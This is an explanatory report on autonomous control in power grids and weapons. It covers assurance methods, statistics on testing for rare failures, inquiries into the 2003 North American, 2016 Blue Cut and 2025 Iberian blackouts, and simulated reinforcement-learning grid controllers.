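# Autonomous AI in power grids and armed conflict: failures, gaps in assurance and legal limits

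## What autonomy and assurance mean in a power grid and in a war

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a person approving them. Power grids have depended on it for decades, with relays that disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, before anyone in a control room could react. Armed forces have long had homing missiles and automatic ship defences. Older automation follows rules written by engineers, while newer artificial intelligence (AI) learns its behaviour from data. Such AI now proposes switching plans to grid operators and targets to military officers, and it steers some drones through the last seconds of an attack. Because mistakes can leave a city without power or kill people, engineers, regulators and lawyers ask for assurance, which means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a system will behave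 acceptably in the conditions of its use.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators must produce power at the instant customers use it. Operators judge this balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which should stay at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency rises when generators produce more than customers draw and falls when they produce less. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes several layers of defence. Heavy spinning turbines resist any change of speed, which gives the other defences a moment to act. Governors, devices on individual generators, sense the shaft slowing and admit more steam. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of many plants from a central location. If frequency still drops too far, relays cut off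 blocks of customers (load shedding) to save the rest of the system.

People in control rooms work more slowly and look further ahead. They watch flows and voltages, tell generators to raise or lower output, switch lines in and out of service, and agree changes with neighbouring operators by telephone and data link. In the United States, about 174 transmission operators each look after a local network, and about 101 balancing authorities match supply to demand in their areas. Reliability coordinators above them have the authority to order action in an emergency.

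Much of this work concerns failures that have not happened yet. Power spreads over every available path, so nobody can send it down one chosen line. When a line fails, its load shifts at once to the others, which may overload and disconnect in turn. To guard against this, the N-1 rule requires the grid to keep working after losing any single major component. Suppose three identical lines share a load of 180 units and each can carry 100. Each carries 60, and if one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limit. If the load rises to 240, each line carries 80 and none is overloaded, but losing one would put 120 on each of the others, more than they can carry.

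The European Union's regulation on operating transmission systems calls that second situation an alert state, in which the system is within every limit but the available remedies could not handle at least one failure on the operator's list. An emergency state begins when the system breaches a limit, and a blackout state begins when part or all of it stops. The rule applies again after each loss. FERC gives 30 minutes as the general maximum for returning the grid to a condition in which it could survive the next-worst failure. In the example, two surviving lines carrying 90 units each would not meet the rule, because losing another would put all 180 units on one line. The operators would have 30 minutes to reduce the total to 100 or find another route.

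The N-1 rule is already a robust form of assurance because it works whatever caused the component to fail. It protects less well against software faults, because one coding error shared by a thousand devices can disable them all at once. The EU regulation has a separate category, the "exceptional contingency", for simultaneous failures with a common cause. FERC's staff see a similar problem in solar and wind plants, whose electronic controls make them more likely to drop out together after a single fault.

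### Four degrees of autonomy

At the lowest degree of autonomy, a decision-support system *recommends* an action, which a person must approve and carry out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a transmission control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for lines likely to overload and offers operators several plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose one, or none, and do the switching themselves. The designers offered several plans because a yes-or-no choice on a single proposal encourages people to trust the tool too much or ignore it. The military counterpart is software that searches sensor data and proposes targets, while an officer decides whether to attack and with what.

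A system that *acts after approval* carries out an action itself once a person has agreed to it. When a tree brings down a local power line, fault-restoration software locates the break, opens the switches on either side of it and closes a link to a neighbouring line, so that customers beyond the break get power by another route. CenterPoint Energy of Houston, one of five utilities in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), required an operator to validate each such operation. A "fire and forget" missile also acts after approval, because the operator picks the target and the missile then guides itself to it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), classes such a missile as semi-autonomous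 if the operator has selected an individual target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of that model" does not, so a missile that hunts for any such tank is selecting its own targets.

Automatic generation control *acts unless stopped*. It continually adjusts power plants' output, and an operator can switch it to manual. The directive's equivalent is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets itself but which a person can halt before the damage becomes unacceptable. Such weapons typically defend ships or bases against missiles that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to approve each shot.

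Governors and load-shedding relays *act alone*, since they finish before a person could intervene. Israel's Harpy munition also acts alone. It circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitting and then dives on it, with no operator choosing which radar. Weapons that act unless stopped and weapons that act alone are both autonomous weapon systems, because once activated they select and engage targets without further human intervention.

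Each increase in autonomy makes the response faster. The U.S. Department of Energy gathered results from 266 restoration operations between April 2013 and March 2014. Fully automatic operations typically took less than a minute, while those that waited for an operator could take five minutes or more. Automatic switching reduced the number of customers interrupted by about 55 percent, compared with 35 percent for switching with manual validation. The reductions in total minutes without power were much closer, at 53 and 47 percent. The difference in customers interrupted is probably larger partly because the department counted only interruptions longer than five minutes, so a repair that waited five minutes for approval could miss the cut-off however well it worked. The utilities also ran different networks, and the two modes were not assigned at random. Removing the operator therefore helped,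 but by less than the difference in customers interrupted suggests.

Dividing autonomy into four degrees is a simplification. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures it along six dimensions, including the authority to commit to an action, the speed of acting and the arrangements for override. Speed affects override, because the right to stop a machine is of little use if the machine finishes before a person has understood what it is doing. Human approval can also be an ineffective safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

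How much a human check helps depends on whether the person and the software tend to err in the same cases. Suppose the software errs in one case out of 100 and the person checking it errs in one out of 20. If the errors are independent, both err in one case out of 2,000. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the only safe upper bound is the smaller of the two rates, one in 100, so the human check might add nothing. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, takes this bound from the mathematician Fréchet. A person who looks at the same misleading radar picture as the software, for example, is not an independent check on it.

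In war, three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bind the people who plan and carry out an attack, however autonomous the weapon is. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

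### Verification, validation and the safety case

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification fits the real task. If a relay's specification is to disconnect a line when the current exceeds 1,000 amperes, a bench test can verify that it does so. Validation would check whether 1,000 amperes is the right threshold for that line in a heatwave. If the threshold is wrong, a relay that meets its specification can still black out a town.

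The Michigan utility DTE is validating its power restoration software in steps. According to *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation*, a 2026 DISTRIBUTECH conference abstract, DTE began a five-year programme in 2023 to bring the software to all 3,300 of its local distribution lines. Engineers first assessed by hand how accurately the software located real faults in the field. The programme is expanding to automatic location, then to isolating faults and restoring power in advisory mode, where the software proposes actions and people do the switching. DTE is therefore collecting evidence at a low degree of autonomy before it considers a higher one. In T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*, a representative of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, said that no standardised performance tests existed for these systems and that the institute was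 developing some.

A safety case gathers such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In the common layout described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a claim ("this controller will not overload a line") rests on evidence such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the part that outsiders can challenge. A thousand successful simulations support the claim only if someone can show that the simulator behaves like the grid. Critics call a badly made safety case "paper safety", a document that merely gives formal approval to a decision already made.

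Learned systems make all of this harder, starting with the specification. Engineers cannot write down, pixel by pixel, what distinguishes a tank from a tractor, so developers train software on examples instead. Verifiers then have little to check the software against except a score on a test set, and assurance depends mostly on validating that the test set resembles the world. The law makes specification harder still, because proportionality requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, and there is no agreed unit for the comparison. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover some abilities of large general-purpose models only after training.

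Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. A grid controller trained on last year's network may have to handle solar farms added this year, and an image classifier trained on summer photographs may be used in snow. Dai and colleagues argue that average performance is a weak guide for this reason. Training rewards a model for fitting typical cases, but the most damaging failures happen when demand surges, sensors degrade and several things go wrong together. They conclude that more autonomous systems need more structure around them, in the form of hard constraints, stress tests, monitoring and a fallback.

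Updates are a separate problem, because the supplier of an AI model may change it without the user's knowledge, whereas aircraft software stays fixed after certification. Earlier evidence then no longer describes the system in use. Lee and colleagues think classical safety cases are not enough on their own for such systems. Feakins and colleagues have more confidence in the established method and blame its new users, who tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found no bad behaviour. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because its test flights did not crash. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a proper safety case runs from the start of development to retirement, which is what a changing model needs. The harder practical problem is that an operator who only rents the model may have no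 access to much of the evidence.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system's true failure rate is p and its trials are independent, the chance that it works n times without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the highest plausible p, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05. That value is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The *R-BED* framework lists the exact counts: 29 failure-free trials put the rate below one in 10, 299 below one in 100, and 2,995 below one in 1,000. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controls for AI software agents, calculates that after ten failure-free trials the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 percent.

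The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. To show a failure rate below one per million hours, a system must run for about three million hours without failing. One system running continuously would need about 342 years. A thousand copies could do it in about four months, but they would share the same code and perhaps the same weather, so their hours would not be independent. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

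Testing can demonstrate less extreme targets. The assessment of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) states that 99 percent confidence in that figure requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests; the formula gives about 46,000. Simulated demands can provide that many tests. Even at a low failure rate per action, failures can add up. At a rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one.

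All these figures assume that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the conditions of actual use, and that the system stays the same. Testing a system on a thousand mild spring days is closer to repeating one trial than to running a thousand independent ones. The Sizewell paper offers a theorem for checking how much confidence remains when independence is in doubt, but no theorem can make up for leaving winter storms out of the tests. A software update restarts the count of trials unless someone can show that the change does not matter. Developers may also have tuned the system to pass, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) treats this possibility as an alternative starting assumption. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record built up while people reviewed every action bounds the failure rate with review, but an operator who plans to remove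 the reviewer needs the rate without review.

Failure rates are hardest to estimate against an opponent who adapts. A certain decoy might fool a missile's seeker in one random scene out of 10,000, which would be a low failure rate if scenes arose only by chance. But an enemy who discovers the decoy will put it in every scene, and the same missile will then fail nearly every time. The Department of Defense therefore requires testing against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, and further tests when the system or its surroundings change. These tests can find weaknesses, but they cannot yield a stable failure rate because the enemy chooses the conditions of the next trial. Power grids face the same problem when a hacker rather than a storm causes the failure.

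Anyone judging an autonomous system, in a substation or on a battlefield, therefore needs to know what it did on its own, what evidence supported its use, and what conditions that evidence came from. If the system went wrong, they also need to know whether the failure lay in the software, the specification, the person supervising it, or the decision to use it there. They then need to know who answered for the harm, or whether it fell into an accountability gap, where existing law offers no one whom a court could fairly hold responsible.

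## Software failures behind real blackouts and losses of power

The North American blackout of 2003, the sudden loss of solar power during California's Blue Cut fire in 2016 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 all involved automatic equipment, but AI caused none of them. Engineers had written the rules for the alarm programs, relays and solar controls, and much of the equipment did what those rules required. These events are useful evidence about AI because investigators reconstructed them in detail and some of the same mechanisms could affect machine-learning systems.

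### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron.

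FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that gave audible and on-screen alarms when a line switched off or a measurement passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14, the program stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up and overflowed the program's buffers, and it issued no further alarms. FirstEnergy had installed nothing to warn the operators that the program had stopped. Correct measurements kept arriving, so the operators could have found problems by paging through their displays, but they had no reason to think they needed to.

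At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a standby server. The alarm program moved in its stalled state, and 13 minutes later the standby failed too. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds now took up to 59. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and had restarted the first server by 15:08. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had solved the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not check with the control room.

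By then FirstEnergy had begun to lose its main 345-kilovolt lines.

| Time | Line lost | Load, as share of emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Above 120% | Relay responded to overload |

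The first three lines failed because the trees beneath them had grown too tall; none of the lines was overloaded. After the first loss, the system no longer met the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct that, but its operators did not know the line was out. They also had software for calculating the effects of the next failure, but the task force found no sign that anyone consulted it that afternoon.

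American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief disconnection on a line the two companies shared, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times between about 15:35 and 15:46 to report voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's operators suspected that the trouble was on somebody else's network. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." In an unusual form of automation bias, the operators had taken the absence of alarms as proof that all was well, so they dismissed callers who had correct information.

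The Midwest ISO, the reliability coordinator overseeing FirstEnergy, also could not see the danger because its software for assessing the grid was effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04. After correcting a data error, an analyst went to lunch and forgot to turn the software's automatic runs back on. When colleagues noticed, the software still could not produce a valid result because it had no record that a line elsewhere in Ohio had failed.

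As the large lines failed, their power moved onto smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and 16 of those failed in turn. The Sammis-Star line then disconnected although nothing had touched it. Its relay was designed to detect short circuits by a low ratio of voltage to current. A severely overloaded line with depressed voltage also has a low ratio, so the relay could not distinguish the two. The task force concluded that the relay had operated as its designers intended. Similar relays then disconnected lines across Ohio and Michigan. By 16:13, about seven minutes after Sammis-Star disconnected, the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

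The task force judged that nobody can stop such a cascade once it has started. It calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented this one by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this and never started doing it manually.

The stalled program was therefore only part of the cause. The lines failed because of contact with trees, and working alarms would have helped only if the operators had been willing to black out part of two cities. The task force also blamed poor tree trimming, weak support from the Midwest ISO and FirstEnergy's limited understanding of its own system. Because of the software fault, people lost the hour in which they could still have acted. The task force's top recommendation was to make compliance with reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

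### The Blue Cut fire of 16 August 2016

In the Blue Cut case, the automatic equipment acted within a fraction of a second, without human involvement. The fire, in southern California's Cajon Pass, caused 15 short circuits on nearby transmission lines during the day. Protective equipment cleared them all normally. The short circuit at 11:45, between two of the three conductors of a 500-kilovolt line, lasted about 42 milliseconds. Solar output fell by 1,178 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, even though the short circuit had not cut off any large solar plant from the grid.

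NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) explains why a fault led to the loss of about 1,200 MW of solar power. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards. The report traces the loss to inverters, the devices that turn direct current from solar panels into alternating current matched to the grid. About 700 MW, or 59 percent, was lost when inverters calculated a false low frequency and disconnected. About 450 MW came from inverters that paused because the voltage had dropped, then returned over about two minutes. Roughly 100 MW disconnected because of excess current inside the inverters, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found. These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.

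The false reading arose from how an inverter measures frequency, the rate at which the voltage wave repeats. At 60 hertz, the wave advances 216 degrees in 10 milliseconds. A short circuit can shift the wave abruptly. If it pushes the wave back 11 degrees in that time, the wave appears to have advanced only 205 degrees, which corresponds to 56.9 hertz. Real inverters use a more elaborate tracking method, but the error is of this kind. The true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or less, and then to wait about five minutes before returning.

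Those settings came from a misunderstanding of a table in one of NERC's standards, which listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz for the western grid. Manufacturers had read the table as an instruction to disconnect, but NERC's investigators read it as permission to disconnect when equipment needed protection.

Testing had not revealed the problem, partly because the tests served a different purpose. Solar developers had to buy safety-certified inverters, and the certification tests drew on a standard for generators below 10 MW on local distribution networks. The main worry on those networks was islanding, in which a small generator keeps a section of line live after the rest of the grid has disconnected. Disconnecting quickly helps prevent islanding, but in a large plant on the transmission system it can cut the grid's power supply when it is most needed. The inverters passed verification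 against a specification that did not fit how they were used, so this was a validation failure.

Once engineers knew what to look for, they could reproduce the error without much difficulty. Manufacturers played substation recordings of the disturbance into their inverters and found that one inverter model calculated a frequency close to the 57-hertz threshold. Simulating the whole grid would not have exposed the fault. When investigators modelled the western grid after the event, they had to leave out the false frequency readings because their software could not represent them.

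Even a bench test that caught the error would have shown only one inverter switching off, which matters little to a grid. The danger was common-mode failure, in which many devices fail together because they share a design, setting or piece of software. Suppose 100 solar plants of 10 MW each have a 1 percent chance of disconnecting wrongly during a short circuit. If they fail independently, the grid loses 10 MW on average, and the chance of losing more than 50 MW is about one in 2,000. If they share a flaw and fail together, the average loss is still 10 MW, but each short circuit has a 1 percent chance of disconnecting all 1,000 MW. Testing a single plant would give the same 1 percent in both cases.

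Grid operators hold enough reserve to cover their largest single loss, such as one big power plant, but during the Blue Cut fire one short circuit cut output from many plants. NERC's investigators simulated a worse event and found that a single fault could lower the voltage at about 7,200 MW of solar inverters. If all of them disconnected and stayed off, frequency would fall far enough to trigger automatic load shedding. The investigators considered this outcome highly unlikely because inverters generally pause their output when voltage is low and then resume.

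The manufacturer of the affected inverters agreed to add a five-second delay before they disconnect for low frequency, long enough for the distortion to pass. NERC planned to alert the industry, and by May 2017 Californian grid companies had identified 11 such solar losses, including four on the day of the fire. The added delay evidently did not remove the other ways in which similar plants can fail together. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid, describes four more disturbances in 2024. In the largest, 28 solar and wind units lost 1,046 MW of output after a fault that protective equipment had cleared correctly.

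Nobody had clearly broken a rule at Blue Cut. NERC found potentially conflicting requirements in its own standard, the certification tests, the electrical code and the plants' connection agreements, so a manufacturer could build a device that met one set of requirements but conflicted with another.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

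Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that builds up and collapses electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it to hold voltage down.

Spain's renewable plants were absorbing some reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Some conventional generators did not provide the voltage support expected under the rules, which did not specify how quickly they had to respond. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some of them earlier, when grid oscillations lowered the voltage, and only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

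Automatic disconnection then turned high voltage into a collapse. Generators in Granada supplying 355 MW disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first of these losses, frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. According to Power Magazine, the last link to France, a direct-current line, shut down at 12:33:24.

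Automatic load shedding worked in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, not for excessive voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

The panel found that many generators had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or suit the grid's needs. Other disconnections remain unexplained because the investigators could not obtain all the data, pv magazine reports. The evidence that shared settings caused disconnections is therefore weaker in Spain than at Blue Cut, where engineers reproduced the error on an inverter.

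Spain also suffered from a lack of automation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) noted that Spanish rules had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but that this capability went unused. The system operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025. As a result, generators disconnected automatically within seconds while people still switched by hand some of the equipment that could have held the voltage down. The panel's mandate excluded liability, which it left to national authorities.

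### Outages attributed to AI

A limited news search in December 2026 found no power outage that an official inquiry had attributed to an AI system, though it could have missed a small or poorly reported case. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026), which sorts 15 major blackouts into categories such as extreme weather, system instability and failed infrastructure, also has no category for AI. However, an AI fault could in principle be hidden in its category for malfunctions of protection or control systems. ENTSO-E's inquiry into a blackout in North Macedonia attributed it to excessive voltage, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

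We can learn little from this record about how safe AI would be in control of a grid. The AI tools in control rooms mainly give advice, so a bad recommendation might be recorded as an operator's mistake. The risk may also grow with use. New York regulators warn that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

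AI data centres have already disturbed a grid by suddenly cutting their demand. When a power line failed near Washington in July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously, and demand on the grid fell by about 3.1 gigawatts in roughly 30 seconds. *Fallen Power Line Reveals Growing Problem of AI Data Centres* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports flickering lights across the region but no outage. The grid took another 11 minutes to settle. This was a common-mode response much like that of the Californian inverters, but it came from the data centres' power equipment, not the AI models running inside them.

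### Which lessons carry over to learned systems

A simple watchdog could have caught the silent failure in Ohio by regularly sending a test alarm through the program and warning someone if nothing came out. It would also catch a learned model that crashes, but not one that keeps running and produces a wrong answer in the usual format, as can happen under distribution shift. FirstEnergy's computer staff faced a similar difficulty at 15:08, when their diagnostics correctly showed that every process was running but not that one of them was doing nothing. Engineers can check some of a learned system's outputs independently. For example, a standard power-flow calculation will show whether a proposed switching plan overloads a line, provided the data about the network are right. They have no equivalent check on a forecast of the next day's demand until they can compare it with actual demand.

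The risk of common-mode failure depends on how widely a system is deployed. A single tool advising one control room has no copies that could fail with it. If a supplier installed the same model at 50 utilities or in a million home batteries, every copy would have the same weaknesses. Differences in local measurements might keep their errors from coinciding, but a large disturbance would present all of them with unusual data at the same moment. Nobody has yet documented copies of a model failing together in a grid, so this is an inference from the inverter failures.

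A shared flaw in a learned model would probably also be harder to repair. At Blue Cut, engineers could add a delay to one threshold, but a neural network's mistake cannot be traced to a single number. Retraining the network may also change its behaviour elsewhere. One manufacturer told NERC that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop pausing at low voltage. By contrast, remote updates could quickly correct every copy of a learned model, although a faulty update would reach every copy just as quickly.

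Speed matters less for AI that gives advice well ahead of time than for AI that acts on its own. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first line failure and the cascade, and with better information they could have prevented it. Spanish operators had 22 seconds, and the Californian inverters disconnected in a hundredth of a second. No one can approve individual actions that quickly, so people have to exercise control beforehand by choosing settings, running tests and imposing limits.

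However, slowing all grid control to human speed would not have made these grids safer, because it would have ruled out some of the automatic protection that both inquiries found missing. The task force found that automatic load shedding in Ohio might have contained the 2003 cascade, and pv magazine reports that the European panel wants renewable plants to control voltage actively.

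## Learned controllers tested on simulated transmission grids

Reinforcement learning produces a controller without the hand-written rules that governed the relays and inverters in those failures. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours those that earn more. Grid operators are interested in these controllers because rerouting power by switching equipment inside substations costs almost nothing and offers far more combinations than a person can check. Letting a program learn by trial and error on a real grid would risk blackouts, so almost all the evidence about these controllers comes from simulators.

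### How a controller learns to run a grid

Most researchers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. Every five minutes of simulated time, the controller observes each generator's output, customers' demand, the load on each line and how the substations are connected. It can then disconnect or reconnect a line, reconfigure a substation, or change generators' output. Switching is nearly free, whereas changing a power plant's output usually means compensating its owner. The controller can alter only one substation per step and must wait before switching the same equipment again.

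Each substation has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Normally everything is joined together and the substation acts as a single junction. Rearranging it means moving some of the connections to the second busbar, which splits the substation into two junctions and changes the routes power can take.

Suppose a substation with two generators, each producing 150 MW, feeds a city over two lines that can carry 180 MW each. The first line has half the impedance of the second, so it takes two-thirds of the power, 200 MW, which is 111 percent of its limit. The controller can remove the overload by moving one generator and the second line to the other busbar. Each generator then feeds only one line, and each line carries 150 MW, or 83 percent of its limit. Disconnecting the first line instead would push all 300 MW onto the second. Without switching, the operator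 would have to cut the two generators by 30 MW in total and pay a plant near the city to make up the difference.

The split removes the overload but does not satisfy the N-1 rule. If the first line now fails, one generator is cut off and the city is 150 MW short. Splitting a substation can also start a cascade. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, describe a European case in which the switch joining two busbars opened and several lines overloaded. The system broke into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers had missed the danger because the model they used for their studies did not represent switches inside substations.

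A simulated run, called an episode, lasts up to a month. If a line stays overloaded for more than two or three steps, the simulator disconnects it, which can start a cascade. The episode ends early and counts as a blackout if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated.

The reward tells the controller what counts as success. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, add up three terms:

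R = 0.1 × survival + 0.3 × line margin + 0.3 × cost

The survival term gives a fixed credit for every step without a blackout. The margin term rises with spare capacity on the lines and falls with overloads and disconnections. The cost term, which is zero or negative, penalises energy losses and payments to generators. These weights are for switching tasks; cost counts for more when the controller changes generation. No term represents the N-1 rule, although spare capacity helps the grid meet it.

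The controllers were trained to maximise the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until the reward arrives. Marchesini and colleagues tried several values of γ and settled on 0.9. At that value, a reward one hour away counts 28 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward four hours away counts less than 1 percent as much. Training therefore did little to reward the controllers for preventing trouble half a day ahead, though their final score depended on lasting a month.

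The number of possible actions is another difficulty. A substation with seven connections has 2⁷ = 128 ways of dividing them between two busbars, or 64 if mirror images are counted once. RL2Grid counts 55 of them as usable actions. Each extra connection roughly doubles the number, and some substations in the larger test grids have more than 65,000 arrangements.

### The competitions, 2019 to 2023

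RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to draw machine-learning researchers to the problem. The first used a grid of 14 substations and allowed only switching, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). In 2020 the organisers moved to 36 substations and then 118, and added an opponent program that disconnected lines without warning. In 2021, controllers also had to raise an alarm when they needed a human operator's help.

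Entries that relied on learning alone rarely won. After the first contest, entries generally acted only when a line approached its limit, and most tested promising actions in the simulator before choosing one. Some did well without learning. An expert system that simulated 200 fixed actions took second place on the 118-substation grid in 2020. The winner in 2022 combined a neural network with the look-ahead search of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. Second place went to a brute-force search whose designers had tried reinforcement learning but could not beat their own method with it. The third-placed team had picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random and used whichever one most reduced the worst overload.

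Trying actions in advance is sensible, but it probably inflated the results. The entrants could test their plans on the same simulated physics later used to score them, whereas a control room has only an approximate model of its grid.

### RL2Grid

Each team in the competitions chose its own inputs and shortlist of actions, which made the methods hard to compare. RL2Grid sets 39 common tasks on seven versions of the 14-, 36- and 118-substation grids. The controller switches equipment in 32 of these tasks and changes generation in the other seven. Some grid versions include planned maintenance, random line failures or batteries. RL2Grid's designers include staff of the transmission operators RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz.

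The switching tasks range from 50 available actions to more than 73,000. Marchesini and colleagues chose the shortlists by running simulations for 72 hours and ranking the actions by how long the grid survived after each one. The controllers therefore had considerable help even at the easiest level, because this ranking had already removed most of the bad options.

The researchers trained several standard algorithms for up to 48 hours each and measured what share of a simulated month passed before a blackout. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts a neural network in small steps to favour actions that turned out better than expected. PPO's average scores at the easiest level were as follows.

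| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

Both rules came from operators' practice and earlier competition entries. Under the idle rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its limit. The recovery rule also uses these quiet periods to return the substations, one at a time, to their original layout. On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised the score of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, from 7 to 86 percent. On the larger grids, the rules raised PPO's scores several-fold, but the scores remained low. A score of 29 percent means a blackout after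 about eight days on average. Controllers that changed generation, which the researchers tested without these rules, never exceeded 25 percent on any grid.

Marchesini and colleagues also tried adding safety limits to the training on the 14-substation grid. One version forbade the controller to leave demand unmet or isolate part of the network, and another gave it a fixed allowance of overloads. The training method penalised each breach and kept raising the penalty while breaches continued. The resulting controllers did poorly at keeping the grid running and still broke the limits, with worse overloads than controllers trained without limits. The researchers suspect that the constrained problem was too hard for the algorithm to optimise.

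That is weak evidence against firm limits in general, because a penalty only discourages a dangerous action, while a filter that checks each action before it reaches the grid could block it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests such a filter in Grid2Op, but its episodes stop after 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, which is too short to show whether the filter would keep a grid running for a month.

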